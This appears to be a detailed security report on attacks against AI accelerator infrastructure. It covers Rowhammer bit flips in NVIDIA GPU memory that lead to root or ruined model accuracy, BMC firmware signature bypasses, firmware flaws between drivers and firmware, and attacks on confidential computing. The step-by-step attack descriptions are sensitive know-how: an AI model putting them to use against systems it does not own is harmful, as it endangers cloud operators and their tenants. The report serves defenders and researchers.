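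The number of reports is also a poor guide to code quality. Metzger and colleagues describe a "seemingly endless tide" of GPU driver vulnerabilities, but a rising count can reflect more searching as well as worse code. In acknowledgements that cover all its products, NVIDIA credits its own offensive research team with 14 consecutive CVE numbers from 2025. It credits another to an automated discovery engine and a team at Tencent. As automated tools make searching easier, counts will probably rise even if the code improves.

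The public records for the October 2025 flaws offer only limited reassurance about actual attacks. The server maker Eviden wrote in *NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026), dated 13 January, that it knew of no exploitation. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) entered "none" under exploitation in the record for the race condition. However, CISA can make such entries very early. It made the same entry for the Windows race on 5 August 2025, three days after the CVE record appeared.

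An attacker who controls the kernel can also delete logs and hide processes, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has used a flaw. Proof of use has to come from operators who investigate their own machines, as NHN Cloud did before its disclosure in December 2026.

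## Laboratory attacks that flip bits in GPU memory

A Rowhammer attack flips bits by disturbing the memory chip itself, so a driver can rely on a corrupted page table even if its code has no mistakes. This breaks an assumption that auditors normally make when reading driver code, which is that memory keeps whatever a program last wrote to it. University researchers first flipped bits in an NVIDIA GPU's memory in 2025 and used the flips to ruin the accuracy of AI models. By August 2026 they could gain root on the host, even with NVIDIA's recommended defence enabled.

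### How Rowhammer works

DRAM, the main memory of computers and GPUs, stores each bit as electric charge in a cell. The cells form rows, and thousands of rows form a bank. To read any part of a row, the chip "activates" the whole row by copying it into a buffer. Each activation makes cells in nearby rows leak a little charge. Cells also leak on their own, so the hardware refreshes every row at least once every few tens of milliseconds.

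A program that activates one row of memory thousands of times between refreshes can drain enough charge from a neighbouring cell to flip its bit. The program reads only its own memory, so page tables don't prevent this. Researchers have attacked CPU memory this way for more than a decade, and newer chips are easier to attack. A flip took about 139,000 activations in DDR3 memory and about 10,000 in DDR4.

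Chip makers responded with target row refresh (TRR), in which the memory chip tracks the rows that a program activates most and refreshes their neighbours early. But the tracker has room for only a few rows, so attackers overflow it by activating enough decoy rows as well as the aggressor, the row whose activations flip bits in its neighbours.

### Why GPUs were harder to attack

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card. The attack faced three obstacles: NVIDIA does not publish how addresses map to rows and banks, GPU memory is slow to respond, and nobody outside the industry knew how the memory's TRR worked.

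The University of Toronto researchers solved the mapping problem by timing memory accesses. When a program alternates between two rows in the same bank, the chip has to close one before it opens the other, and the delay shows which addresses share a bank.

Activating rows fast enough was harder. A read from GPU memory takes about 300 nanoseconds, compared with about 60 for CPU memory, and the test card refreshed every row every 23 milliseconds, more often than most CPU memory does. A simple attack program achieved about 100,000 activations between refreshes. The card's tracker could follow 16 rows per bank, so an attack had to activate at least 17. That left fewer than 6,000 activations per row, but flipping the weakest cell the researchers found took about 12,300.

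The researchers made up the difference by using the GPU's parallelism. Many threads can wait for memory at once, so the researchers spread the reads over groups of threads and added short delays to keep the reads in step with the memory refreshes. This gave them about 393,000 activations across 24 rows, or 16,000 per row, which was barely enough.

### GPUHammer and model accuracy

The card was an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. Cloud providers also rent out this model. Hammering each memory bank for about 30 hours produced eight bit flips in four banks.

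Even so few flips can ruin a model's accuracy. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number with a sign, an exponent and a fraction. Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 typically multiplies the weight by 65,536, and one such weight can distort everything the network computes after it. Lin and colleagues tried four of their flips on five image-recognition models. Two of the flips hit that exponent bit and cut average accuracy from 71% to about 0.1%. The other two hit the fraction and had almost no effect.

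The attacker and the victim had to take turns using the same GPU, with a memory manager that immediately gives one program's freed memory to the next. This let the attacker place the victim's weights over a weak cell. The attacker did not need to know which weight would be hit. After eight random placements, accuracy had already fallen by an average of more than 99% of its original value.

The researchers reported the attack to NVIDIA on 15 January 2025, and later to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. NVIDIA confirmed the problem and asked them to hold back their code until 12 August. NVIDIA's *Security Notice* (2025), published in July, called Rowhammer an industry-wide DRAM issue. The company's main advice was to switch on error-correcting memory, which stopped the attack.

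### Two attacks on GPU page tables

GPUHammer could sabotage a model but gave the attacker no new access. An attacker could gain that access by targeting the GPU page tables, which determine what memory a program can reach, because they sit in the same memory chips as users' data.

Two teams published such attacks on 2 April 2026, and the Toronto group published a third, GPUBreach, the next day. All three attacks assumed that error correction was off.

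The first team, Hu, Brown and colleagues from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, Georgia Tech and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also set out to learn how common the weakness was. *GDDRHammer* reports that hammering the rows on both sides of a victim row lowered the activations needed to flip a bit from about 13,000 to 8,500. The team had to find those rows by experiment because the chips do not lay rows out in address order. They also found that the tracker mostly samples activations early in each refresh interval, so they hit the aggressor rows in the last fifth of it.

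On the same RTX A6000, the new method produced 379 flips in four banks and the Toronto group's code produced 11, so the improvement came from the technique rather than a weaker card. The team then tested 25 cards. Sixteen of 17 RTX A6000s had flips, at rates from 233 to 4,051 per gigabyte, so results from one card are of little use in predicting how quickly an attack would work on another. None of the eight newer RTX 6000 Ada cards had any flips.

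The second team, Wan, Guo and colleagues, worked at Clemson, Purdue, Rochester, the University of Western Australia and the company HydroX AI. In *GeForge*, they flipped 1,171 bits on an RTX 3060, a common desktop card, and 202 on an RTX A6000, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). Some press reports credit the larger figure to *GPUHammer*, but *GPUHammer* never tested an RTX 3060.

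GeForge corrupts an entry in the page directory, the level above the last page table, so that the GPU treats a page of the attacker's data as a page table. The attacker can then fill that page with any addresses. GDDRHammer reaches the same result by changing an entry in the page table itself.

| Attack | Card and flips | What the attacker gained | Works with IOMMU on? | Works with error correction on? |
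|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (July 2025) | RTX A6000: 8 in four banks | Damage to another program's model | Does not involve host memory | No |
| GDDRHammer (April 2026) | RTX A6000: 379 in four banks | All GPU and host memory | No | No |
| GeForge (April 2026) | RTX 3060: 1,171; RTX A6000: 202 | All GPU and host memory, and root | No | No |
| GPUBreach (April 2026) | RTX A6000: 34 in six banks | All GPU memory, and root | Yes | No |
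| GPUThor (August 2026) | RTX A6000: about 14,300 per bank | Root, or a crashed GPU | Yes | Yes |

### GPUBreach, from a flipped bit to root

GPUBreach needed fewer flips than the other two April attacks but achieved more. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports 34 flips, nine of them in positions that would redirect a page table entry far enough to be useful. Each usable flip took about three hours to find. An attacker can search for them in advance, using only its own memory on the target card.

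Next, the attacker has to make the driver place a page table over a weak cell. NVIDIA's driver keeps page tables in 2 MB regions, and the first region is far from any user's data. When it fills up, the driver takes another from the pool that also supplies user programs. The researchers' program filled the first region with many small mappings, used a timing difference to detect when the driver needed a new region, and released the memory containing the weak cell at that moment. The driver then put the new page tables there.

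The program then hammered the neighbouring rows, which it still owned, until a bit flipped in the physical address in a page table entry. One of the program's virtual addresses now pointed to a different page. The program had labelled all its pages beforehand, so it could tell from the contents whether this page was also its own. If not, it rearranged the pages and tried again. It needed two attempts on average. It then released the page it had reached and steered a second set of page tables into the freed space. From then on it could edit its own page tables and reach any address in GPU memory. The whole sequence took less than 20 seconds once the weak cells were known.

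Before attacking the host, the researchers used this access to recover a private key from NVIDIA's post-quantum cryptography library in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges, although each key stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds. They also copied weights from a running language model. Removing a single branch instruction from the GPU code of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library, reduced the accuracy of five image models from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. Checking the models' weights would not reveal this attack, because the weights had not changed.

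#### Getting past the IOMMU

A GPU page table entry also records whether its address is in GPU memory or host memory. An attacker who can edit the entry can point it at host memory, which the GPU will then read or write by DMA. GDDRHammer and GeForge do this directly. They can reach any host address, including the kernel's data, if the IOMMU is off, but an enabled IOMMU confines both attacks to GPU memory. According to Schneier on Security, the IOMMU is off by default in BIOS settings.

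GPUBreach writes only to host memory that the IOMMU allows the GPU to access. This memory includes some of the driver's buffers, because the GSP, the processor that runs NVIDIA's closed firmware, writes messages for the driver there. The driver's programmers assumed that only trusted hardware would write to these buffers. Once an attacker controls the GPU's page tables, an ordinary GPU program can also write to the buffers.

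One kind of message includes a count of how many entries it occupies. The driver copied that number of entries into a kernel buffer with room for 16, without checking the count. A forged message with a larger count made the driver write past the end of the buffer, overwriting pointers that it used shortly afterwards. The researchers could then write four bytes to any kernel address, which they used to give their process root privileges.

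The IOMMU had worked as designed. The mistake was in the driver, where Lin and colleagues found dozens of places that used values from the GPU without checking them. This part of the attack worked on every driver version they tried, from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. They also ran it on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card, but had to simulate the bit flips because neither card produced real ones.

The attacker must learn the kernel's randomised addresses through some other leak, and methods for doing this have been published. The forged messages break communication with the GSP, so the GPU needs a reset afterwards, and the operator of a busy server would probably notice.

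The Toronto group reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA on 11 November 2025 and later to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice. Google paid a $600 bounty. A notice about memory chips seems an incomplete response, since NVIDIA could block the attack's last step with a driver update that checks every value arriving from the GPU. The attacker would still control GPU memory but not the host.

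### Error-correcting memory and its limits

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra check bits with the data. These workstation cards seem to store one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data, which is enough to correct any single flipped bit and to detect, but not correct, any two. Three or more flips can look like a different single-bit error, and the hardware then "corrects" the wrong bit and passes on bad data.

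ECC stopped GPUHammer and the April attacks because the bit flips they caused were rare and isolated. Many operators leave it off anyway. On the RTX A6000, ECC takes up about 6% of the memory, and it slowed AI workloads by 3% to 10% in the GPUHammer tests. The Toronto group found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

In August 2026 the group showed in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) that ECC was not enough protection either. Earlier attacks had activated the aggressor row about as often as each decoy, which wasted most of the available activations. Reading the aggressor more often had not helped, because the GPU merges repeated reads of the same row into one. The researchers avoided the merging by having different groups of threads read different parts of the row. They also found that TRR acts only about once in every 72 refresh intervals,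 so they could use longer patterns. Each aggressor row then received 6.6 times as many activations as in GPUHammer.

On an RTX A6000, flips per bank rose from 2 in GPUHammer to 14,311. Across four card models with ECC off, the researchers counted 387 places where two bits had flipped within the same 16 bytes and two where three had. By their counts, that is about one uncorrectable error per 500 flips.

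In a further test with ECC switched on, an A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one made the GPU unusable until it was reset. An attacker could repeat this to deny service, and could get the card scrapped, because the GPU flags itself as defective and eligible for return after nine such errors in one bank or 512 in total.

The researchers also obtained root. A triple flip can pass through ECC undetected, as the theory predicts. Double flips are also usable, because the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to shut down after it detects one, and the attacker's program can use the corrupted page table in the meantime. The researchers ran the attack with ECC enabled on only one card model, the A6000. The other three were cloud cards whose provider gave them no way to enable it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* incorrectly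 credits the attack with root on all four models with ECC enabled.

The researchers reported GPUThor to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026 and agreed to an embargo until 25 August. NVIDIA published its notice on 21 August, and the researchers planned to release their code on 15 November. OSG (2026), a US consortium for shared research computing, passed the guidance on to its members and noted that the attack had no CVE number. Scanners that look only for CVE records would therefore miss it.

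NVIDIA still recommends ECC, along with the IOMMU, monitoring of memory errors and limits on untrusted workloads, according to OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access*. This remains sensible advice because ECC blocks the older attacks and makes GPUThor much slower. ECC also counts the errors it corrects, and because single flips vastly outnumber double ones, an operator who monitors that count should see it rise well before an attack succeeds.

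Software updates cannot repair the memory chips, but NVIDIA could make the attacks harder by storing page tables physically apart from users' data or by randomising the tables' locations. Chips that count the activations of every row would offer fuller protection. The DDR5 standard already describes this mechanism, but GPU memory would have to adopt it.

### Which types of memory the researchers tested

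Every confirmed bit flip was in GDDR6 memory on NVIDIA Ampere cards. The large GPUs that companies use to train AI models mostly have high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips, and there is little evidence on whether these attacks work against it.

| Memory | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6, Ampere cards | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 and 3060 | Flips on every model |
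| GDDR6, Ampere laptop card | RTX 3080 | No flips |
| GDDR6X, as listed in *GDDRHammer* | Eight RTX 6000 Ada cards | No flips |
| HBM2e | Four banks of one A100 | No flips |
| HBM3 | None in these studies | Unknown |
| GDDR7 | Unspecified cards, in a press report | No successful attack |

The A100 result comes from GPUHammer, the weakest of the five attacks. It found two flips per bank on an A6000, where GPUThor later found more than 14,000, so GPUHammer's failure on an A100 is poor evidence that the card is safe. The A100's memory chips also have built-in ECC, which may have hidden single flips. Researchers with specialised test equipment have flipped bits in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 activations, so HBM itself is not immune.

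None of the experiments included the H100, which uses HBM3. The GDDRHammer and GeForge teams say on their shared project page, *GPU Memory Exploits*, that the A100 and H100 are not currently affected. They attribute this to ECC in the chips, which "likely masks single-bit flips", and warn that attacks that flip multiple bits might get past it.

It is unclear whether GDDR6X or a newer version of GDDR6 protected the RTX 6000 Ada cards. The GDDRHammer paper lists them as GDDR6X, but the project page describes all 25 test cards as GDDR6. Tom's Hardware reports that GDDR7 cards also withstood testing, but none of the 25 cards in the paper used GDDR7.

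### What this means for shared cloud GPUs

The risk is clearest where a provider runs several customers' containers on one GDDR6 card, since the customers share a kernel driver and memory chips. GPUBreach works both when programs take turns on the GPU and when they run side by side under NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service. A malicious customer could read the others' models and then take over the host.

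Giving each customer a whole GPU through a virtual machine should confine GPUBreach to that virtual machine, as it does other driver flaws, but none of the teams tested this arrangement. The provider would still face the risk of customers using GPUThor to damage cards on purpose.

GPUBreach does not work where several virtual machines take turns on one GPU through vGPU, because NVIDIA disables the memory feature that the attack uses to place page tables. Multi-Instance GPU gives each customer separate memory channels, so Lin and colleagues argued in 2025 that one customer could not hammer another's data. But GPUBreach starts by corrupting the attacker's own page tables, which this separation may not prevent. The GPUBreach paper lists the outcome as unknown for both Multi-Instance GPU and confidential computing.

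Nobody has demonstrated a break-in to a real cloud service by flipping bits in GPU memory. The Toronto group ran GPUBreach on its own isolated machines, and in the GPUThor study it only counted flips on the cloud cards. But the attacks can do harm even without a second customer, because on a workstation or a university server, GPUBreach and GPUThor let any user who is allowed to run GPU programs become root.

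## Flaws in accelerator and server firmware

GPUBreach reached the host because NVIDIA's driver accepted values from the GPU's firmware without checking them. Some firmware has the reverse flaw and accepts whatever a driver sends. An AI server also runs firmware outside its accelerators, most importantly on the baseboard management controller (BMC). This small computer on the motherboard lets administrators control the server remotely, even when the server is off.

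### How a device checks its firmware

Manufacturers usually store firmware in a flash chip, which keeps its contents without power and can be rewritten by an update. To stop attackers from installing altered firmware, the manufacturer computes a hash, a short value that changes if any byte of the firmware changes, and signs it with a private key. The device recomputes the hash and uses the matching public key, which it stores, to check the signature against it.

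An update program checks the signature on a new firmware image before writing the image to flash, and secure boot repeats the check every time the device starts. Without secure boot, someone who found another way to write to the flash chip could avoid the check. During secure boot, permanent code in the chip verifies the first piece of firmware, which verifies the next, and so on. Engineers call the permanent code and its key the "root of trust" because every later check depends on them.

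A valid signature shows who made the firmware, but the firmware may still have flaws. An old version with a known flaw also has a valid signature, so an attacker may be able to reinstall it and exploit the flaw, which is called a rollback or downgrade attack. A device can block this by storing a minimum version number in fuses that can't be reset once set. The manufacturer can also switch to a new signing key and make new firmware reject the old key.

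Supermicro, a large maker of AI servers, took more than a year and three rounds of fixes to correct one error in how its BMCs check firmware signatures. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) explains how researchers at Binarly, a firmware security company, kept bypassing the fixes. Each firmware image contains a table that lists its regions and marks those the signature covers. The BMC read this table from the uploaded image before verifying that it was genuine. The researchers moved the original code to unused space, supplied a new table that pointed there, and put their own code where the BMC would run it. The check passed because the hash still covered only genuine bytes.

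Supermicro's first fix, in January 2025, limited where regions could start and which ones could count as signed. The researchers found a permitted address for the genuine code and replaced the bootloader, which starts the BMC's operating system. The second fix required the table to sit at a fixed address inside some listed region, but it dropped the earlier limits. The researchers met this requirement with a one-byte region marked as unsigned. Only the third fix, in January 2026, made the table itself part of the signed data. Ivanov (2025) had reported in September that a similar flaw on another Supermicro board also let an attacker bypass the BMC's root of trust.

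The final fix also blocks rollback, apparently as a side effect, because older images put the BMC's kernel at an address that the new check rejects. Supermicro did not change its signing keys, so the signatures on the vulnerable versions remain valid, and Ivanov recommends replacing the keys. On one of the two boards Binarly examined, the new check runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system instead of the more protected environment that ran the old check, so an attacker with root on that BMC could potentially bypass it.

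### Why a firmware compromise can outlast the operating system

Malicious code in a BMC's firmware survives an operating system reinstallation, which rewrites the server's disks but not the separate flash chip that holds the firmware. InfoQ (2026) reported researchers' warnings that attackers could use a BMC this way to stay on a server. The BMC runs its firmware on its own processor, and antivirus software and other monitoring tools on the host cannot inspect the BMC's memory. At most, they might notice its effects on the host.

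NVIDIA's offensive research team found 18 flaws in widely used BMC firmware from AMI and built nine working exploits, according to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*. The team first presented the work in 2023. From the BMC, the researchers used the remote keyboard and screen to change the host's boot settings, and opened a command line on the host without a password. Secure Boot was already off on that server, but they confirmed that the BMC could also switch it off by writing directly to the flash chip that holds the host's startup settings. The BMC's login code had a buffer overflow that an attacker could reach without credentials, and the firmware lacked standard defences, such as randomised addresses, that make such errors harder to exploit.

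Persistence is a particular problem for clouds that rent out whole physical servers, because the next customer gets the same BMC. In 2019, the firmware security company Eclypsium showed that malicious BMC firmware could survive a change of customer on such a cloud, as the company recalls in *A Historic First*. To remove the malicious firmware, a provider has to rewrite the flash chip with known-good firmware. The BMC's own update function may be unsuitable for this, because a compromised BMC can falsely report that the update succeeded.

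Some accelerator firmware is easier to clean. NVIDIA's driver loads the firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP) from the host's disk when it starts, so installing a clean driver and resetting the GPU should remove altered code from that processor. But the VBIOS, which prepares the GPU before the driver takes over, stays in flash on the card.

### Flaws at the border between driver and firmware

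A driver and firmware exchange commands through memory that both can access. On a shared machine, those commands may come from a customer's virtual machine, so the firmware has to check every value. Two CVE records from July 2026 describe firmware that did not check values properly. Both were filed by Imagination Technologies, a British company that licenses GPU designs to chip makers. Its designs go mainly into mobile, automotive and consumer devices, according to Cyber Security News' *GPU Driver Vulnerabilities in Imagination Let Attackers Gain Kernel Access Remotely*. The flaws matter here mostly as documented examples of a problem that any shared accelerator can have.

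In CVE-2026-45203, the firmware read the size of a command from shared memory and checked it, then read it from the same place again when it carried out the command. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-45203* (2026), a copy of the record, explains that a malicious driver could change the size between the check and the use. The firmware would then write outside the memory that the host's kernel should be able to affect. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit had the same type of error with file paths. The standard remedy is to copy the value once into private memory, then check and use only the copy.

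The second flaw, CVE-2026-49745, needs no precise timing. A guest virtual machine gives the firmware the address of a buffer for performance data, and the firmware writes there without checking that the address belongs to the guest. According to the record's title in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-49745* (2026), the firmware writes by DMA through its own memory mappings, and the write can land in the firmware's private data. The guest can therefore use the firmware to write to memory it cannot access itself.

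Both flaws score 7.8, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-45203* (2026) and CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49745* (2026). The second flaw's score seems low, because Imagination's record lists its impact as "Escaping Virtualization", and counting that escape would have raised the score to 8.8. OpenCVE's entry for the first flaw reports no known exploitation.

Imagination fixed both flaws in version 26.1 RTM2 of its driver development kit. Chip makers build this kit into their own products, so a device's owner has to wait for the chip maker and the device maker to pass the fix on.

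The company's own bulletins list at least five earlier flaws, all posted on 10 January 2025, that let a guest make the firmware read or write outside the guest's memory (Imagination Technologies, 2026). One of these, CVE-2024-52936, was in the code for hardware performance measurement, as were both of the July 2026 flaws. Another error recurred within a year. RedGem's *CVE-2025-58407* (2025), from November 2025, describes a race condition that lets a guest access memory outside its own, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-45197* (2026), from September 2026, describes a race condition on the same variable. Neither record shows whether the first fix was incomplete or a later change undid it.

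Correctly signed firmware can also start from unsafe data. NVD's *CVE-2026-45198* describes Imagination firmware on devices with a protected environment alongside the normal operating system. The firmware followed a pointer stored in the normal system's memory when it saved or restored its internal data, so an attacker who controlled that system's kernel could influence how the firmware started without altering any signed code.

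### CVE-2024-54085, a BMC flaw that attackers exploited

AMI, whose firmware NVIDIA's team had tested, sells its MegaRAC BMC software to more than a dozen server manufacturers. In 2025 Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC that let anyone who could reach the BMC over a network take control without a password. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* gives the technical details.

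The flaw was in the BMC's version of Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers. Redfish can accept requests from the server's own operating system over an internal link, and MegaRAC could let these through without a password. The software identified these requests by an address in one of their headers. The BMC's web server added the true address to that header after any text the sender put there, but the software read only the first part. A remote sender could therefore pass as the server's operating system and create an administrator account.

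Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on the HPE Cray XD670, a server used for AI work, on physical machines and in an emulator. It tested an ASUS server only in an emulator, and identified the flaw in an ASRock Rack device by reading the code. An attacker who exploits the flaw could install malware, replace firmware, keep a server rebooting indefinitely or damage hardware by raising voltages. A search of the public internet found about 1,000 exposed interfaces that might be vulnerable. Eclypsium scored the flaw 10.0 for exposed machines and 9.6 for those reachable only from a neighbouring network.

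Eclypsium's researchers found the flaw while following up a similar bypass from 2023, which AMI had fixed. They could not tell whether that fix or some other change had introduced the new flaw, which was close to the old one.

AMI could not update the servers itself, so it gave the fix to server manufacturers, which had to build it into their own firmware and notify customers. HPE was early, with corrected firmware dated 29 January 2025 (Cyware, *Critical Vulnerability in HPE Cray Servers Poses Authentication Bypass Threat*, 2025) and an advisory published on 11 March (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2025). News of the flaw spread a week later with The Hacker News' *New Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Enables Remote Server Takeover and Bricking* (2025).

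Other manufacturers took longer. GIXtools' *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns* dates Lenovo's fix to 17 April. Field Effect's *ASUS issues own patch for severe AMI MegaRAC vulnerability* (2025) reported on 23 April that ASUS had released a fix. According to TechRadar's *Asus patches security flaw which could have bricked servers*, it covered four motherboards. GIGABYTE's *AMI MegaRAC SPx Redfish Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) listed fixed versions on 25 April. Eclypsium's report had included a short program that created an administrator account, so customers of the slower manufacturers were exposed to a published attack for about five weeks with no fix to install. They could still cut the BMC off from untrusted networks, as Eclypsium recommended.

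Some warnings also gave the wrong CVE number. An alert from the United Arab Emirates' Cyber Security Council, which ADGM published on its website, called the flaw CVE-2024-540385, with an extra digit, so anyone who searched an inventory for that number would have found nothing.

In March, Eclypsium knew of no attacks. On 25 June, CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which it does only when there is evidence of active exploitation. Eclypsium says this was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. US federal agencies had until 16 July to fix it (NVD, *CVE-2024-54085*). CISA did not identify the attackers or victims in its alert, so the listing confirms that attacks happened, but not how many there were or whether any involved AI servers.

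### Other recent findings in AI server firmware

NVIDIA's HGX systems, which combine several GPUs in one unit, have a second controller for the GPU hardware, the HGX Management Controller. The UAE council's March 2025 alert, again published by ADGM, described CVE-2024-0114, a flaw in eight-GPU Hopper systems with a severity score of 8.1. It let a BMC administrator become an administrator on the second controller. The update that fixed it also fixed a VBIOS flaw that a tenant with GPU access could use to disrupt service.

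A flaw with the same effect then appeared in the next generation. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-23337* lists GB200, GB300 and B300 systems as affected and gives a score of 6.7. NVIDIA published its bulletin on 16 September 2025. To exploit either flaw, an attacker must already have administrator rights on the BMC. That requirement is less reassuring after CVE-2024-54085, which let attackers gain those rights on other manufacturers' servers without a password.

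The DGX Spark, NVIDIA's desktop computer for AI developers, has had a series of firmware flaws. An update in November 2025 fixed fourteen, according to BeyondMachines. The worst, CVE-2025-33187, let a privileged user reach protected areas of the chip, according to ADGM's copy of the alert. In August 2026, NVIDIA disclosed an out-of-bounds write in the Spark's system firmware, which scores 8.2 in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026). Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) advises users of versions before 1.110.13 to update. Both flaws require high privileges, so they would mainly help an attacker who already controls the operating system and wants to reach the layers beneath it.

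Companies that run large numbers of GPUs now look for BMC flaws themselves. The internal attack team at CoreWeave, which rents out GPU servers, found that a Supermicro BMC would run commands hidden in its email settings. Supermicro scored the flaw 7.2 because the attacker needs administrator rights, but listed permanent compromise of the controller among the possible effects. Vulners lists the flaw as *CVE-2026-3820 Supermicro BMC's SMTP service contains a command injection vulnerability*, but Supermicro's own notice heads its list of affected boards with CVE-2025-12006, the number of one of the signature flaws that Binarly found.

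The problem extends well beyond AMI and Supermicro. In August 2026 the network security company runZero announced flaws in eight families of management controllers, including Dell's iDRAC, HPE's iLO and the open-source OpenBMC. It withheld the technical details while manufacturers prepared fixes, so outsiders could not yet judge how serious each flaw was.

Old flaws also remain on servers for years. Techzine reported in July 2026 that researchers at Lava had found more than 24,000 servers with an old BMC vulnerability. One HPE management page displayed a ransom note demanding 0.3 bitcoin, but the researchers did not take this as proof of widespread attacks. They warned that several customers may share one physical GPU server, so a single compromised BMC could expose all their workloads.

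### Confidential computing and attestation

Someone who rents a server normally has to trust the provider's staff, hypervisor and firmware. Confidential computing aims to make most of that trust unnecessary. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, which are CPU features, encrypt a virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor cannot read. NVIDIA extended the idea to GPUs with its Hopper generation. The driver inside the protected virtual machine and the GPU establish a secret key, and each encrypts data before sending it to the other. The H100 holds the data unencrypted in its own memory, but the chip blocks access from the host, and the memory is hard to tap because it sits in the same package as the processor.

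Attestation gives the customer evidence that the GPU is genuine and runs the expected firmware. Each GPU has its own private key, and NVIDIA certifies the matching public key. The customer sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU returns a signed report containing that number and hashes of its firmware and settings. Including the number prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The customer then compares the hashes with reference values from NVIDIA. A match shows which firmware the GPU loaded, but not that the firmware is free of flaws. A customer who accepts every version NVIDIA has signed is therefore open to rollback to an older, flawed version.

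Gu and colleagues, who had to infer much of this design from the outside, reported the weaknesses they found to NVIDIA.

The GPU's protection also depends on the CPU's protection, because the data and the shared key sit in the virtual machine's memory. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3023, February 2026* (2026) lists flaws in components of AMD server processors, including SEV-SNP and the IOMMU, and three of the flaws are rated high. AMD and outside auditors found them, and operators need a BIOS update from the server maker to fix them.

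Physical attacks have done more damage to confidential computing. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix built a device for less than $1,000 that records the traffic between a server's CPU and its DDR5 memory. Intel's and AMD's encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled value, so the researchers could recognise repeated values and work out secret keys, including those that Intel machines use to sign attestation reports. They could then forge reports for a virtual machine that had no protection, and used this to defeat NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing without breaking the GPU itself. A customer could receive convincing reports while the AI workload ran where the provider could read it. *Battering RAM*, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, had already defeated Intel's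 and AMD's protections on older DDR4 servers with a device that cost about $50.

Intel and AMD replied that attacks requiring physical access are outside these products' threat model, the set of attacks the products are designed to resist. AMD said it planned no fix. The reply is consistent with their documentation, and the exclusion matters little to customers who worry mainly about hackers or other tenants. But many customers buy confidential computing to protect their data from the provider, whose staff can open the server. These customers still depend on the provider's locks, cameras and hiring, which an attestation report does not cover.

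## Custom AI chips and the limits of outside testing

Most public research on accelerator security concerns NVIDIA's GPUs, partly because anyone can buy one. Google, Amazon, Intel, Huawei and several phone makers have designed their own AI chips, and outsiders know far less about the flaws in these. Some of the chips could only be rented until 2026, others still can only be rented, and the makers don't publish much of the code that runs them.

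### What is public about each chip

| Chip | Who can get the hardware | What the maker publishes | Where the maker announces flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Google Cloud customers, by rental; some buyers since 2026 | Compiler and programming tools, but not the firmware | Google Cloud security bulletins |
| AWS Trainium and Inferentia | AWS customers, by rental | Kernel driver and programming tools, but not the firmware | AWS security bulletins |
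| Intel Gaudi | Anyone who buys a server that contains it | A Linux kernel driver, but not the firmware | Intel security advisories |
| Huawei Ascend | Mostly buyers in China | Parts of the software | Huawei security notices and advisories |
| Phone and laptop NPUs | Anyone who buys the device | Often the kernel driver, rarely the firmware | Bulletins from the phone or chip maker |

Google developed the TPU for its own services and later rented it out. It first delivered TPUs to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026), but it still keeps most of them. Google executive Vahdat (2026) wrote in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* that the company had nearly 100 TPU customers by November, including AI labs, trading firms and universities. *'The next generation of AI will require a diverse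 range of compute'* (Hale, 2026) reports that Oracle's cloud will offer TPUs in 2027. No flaw in the driver or firmware of a data-centre TPU is widely known.

Amazon has so far only rented out its Trainium and Inferentia chips, but it plans to ship complete Trainium systems to buyers in late 2027, according to *Amazon to Sell Trainium AI Chips Directly, Taking On Nvidia* (Faisal, 2026). In May 2026, AWS (2026) announced new machine images for both chips that fixed two flaws in the Linux kernel, CVE-2026-43284 and CVE-2026-43500. Huawei (2026) published a notice about them too. Many companies use Linux, and each has to tell its own customers when Linux has a flaw. By contrast, a flaw in Trainium's firmware would become public only if AWS or the finder chose to announce it.

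Intel's Gaudi has a longer public record. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-32677* (2026) describes a path traversal flaw in gaudi-container-runtime, the program that makes Gaudi chips available inside containers. In a path traversal, a crafted file path leads a program outside the directory it should stay in. Intel disclosed the flaw in August 2026 with a severity score of 5.4 and fixed it in version 1.24.0. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit does the same job for GPUs and has also had mistakes with file paths, so programs that do this job are probably prone to this kind of error.

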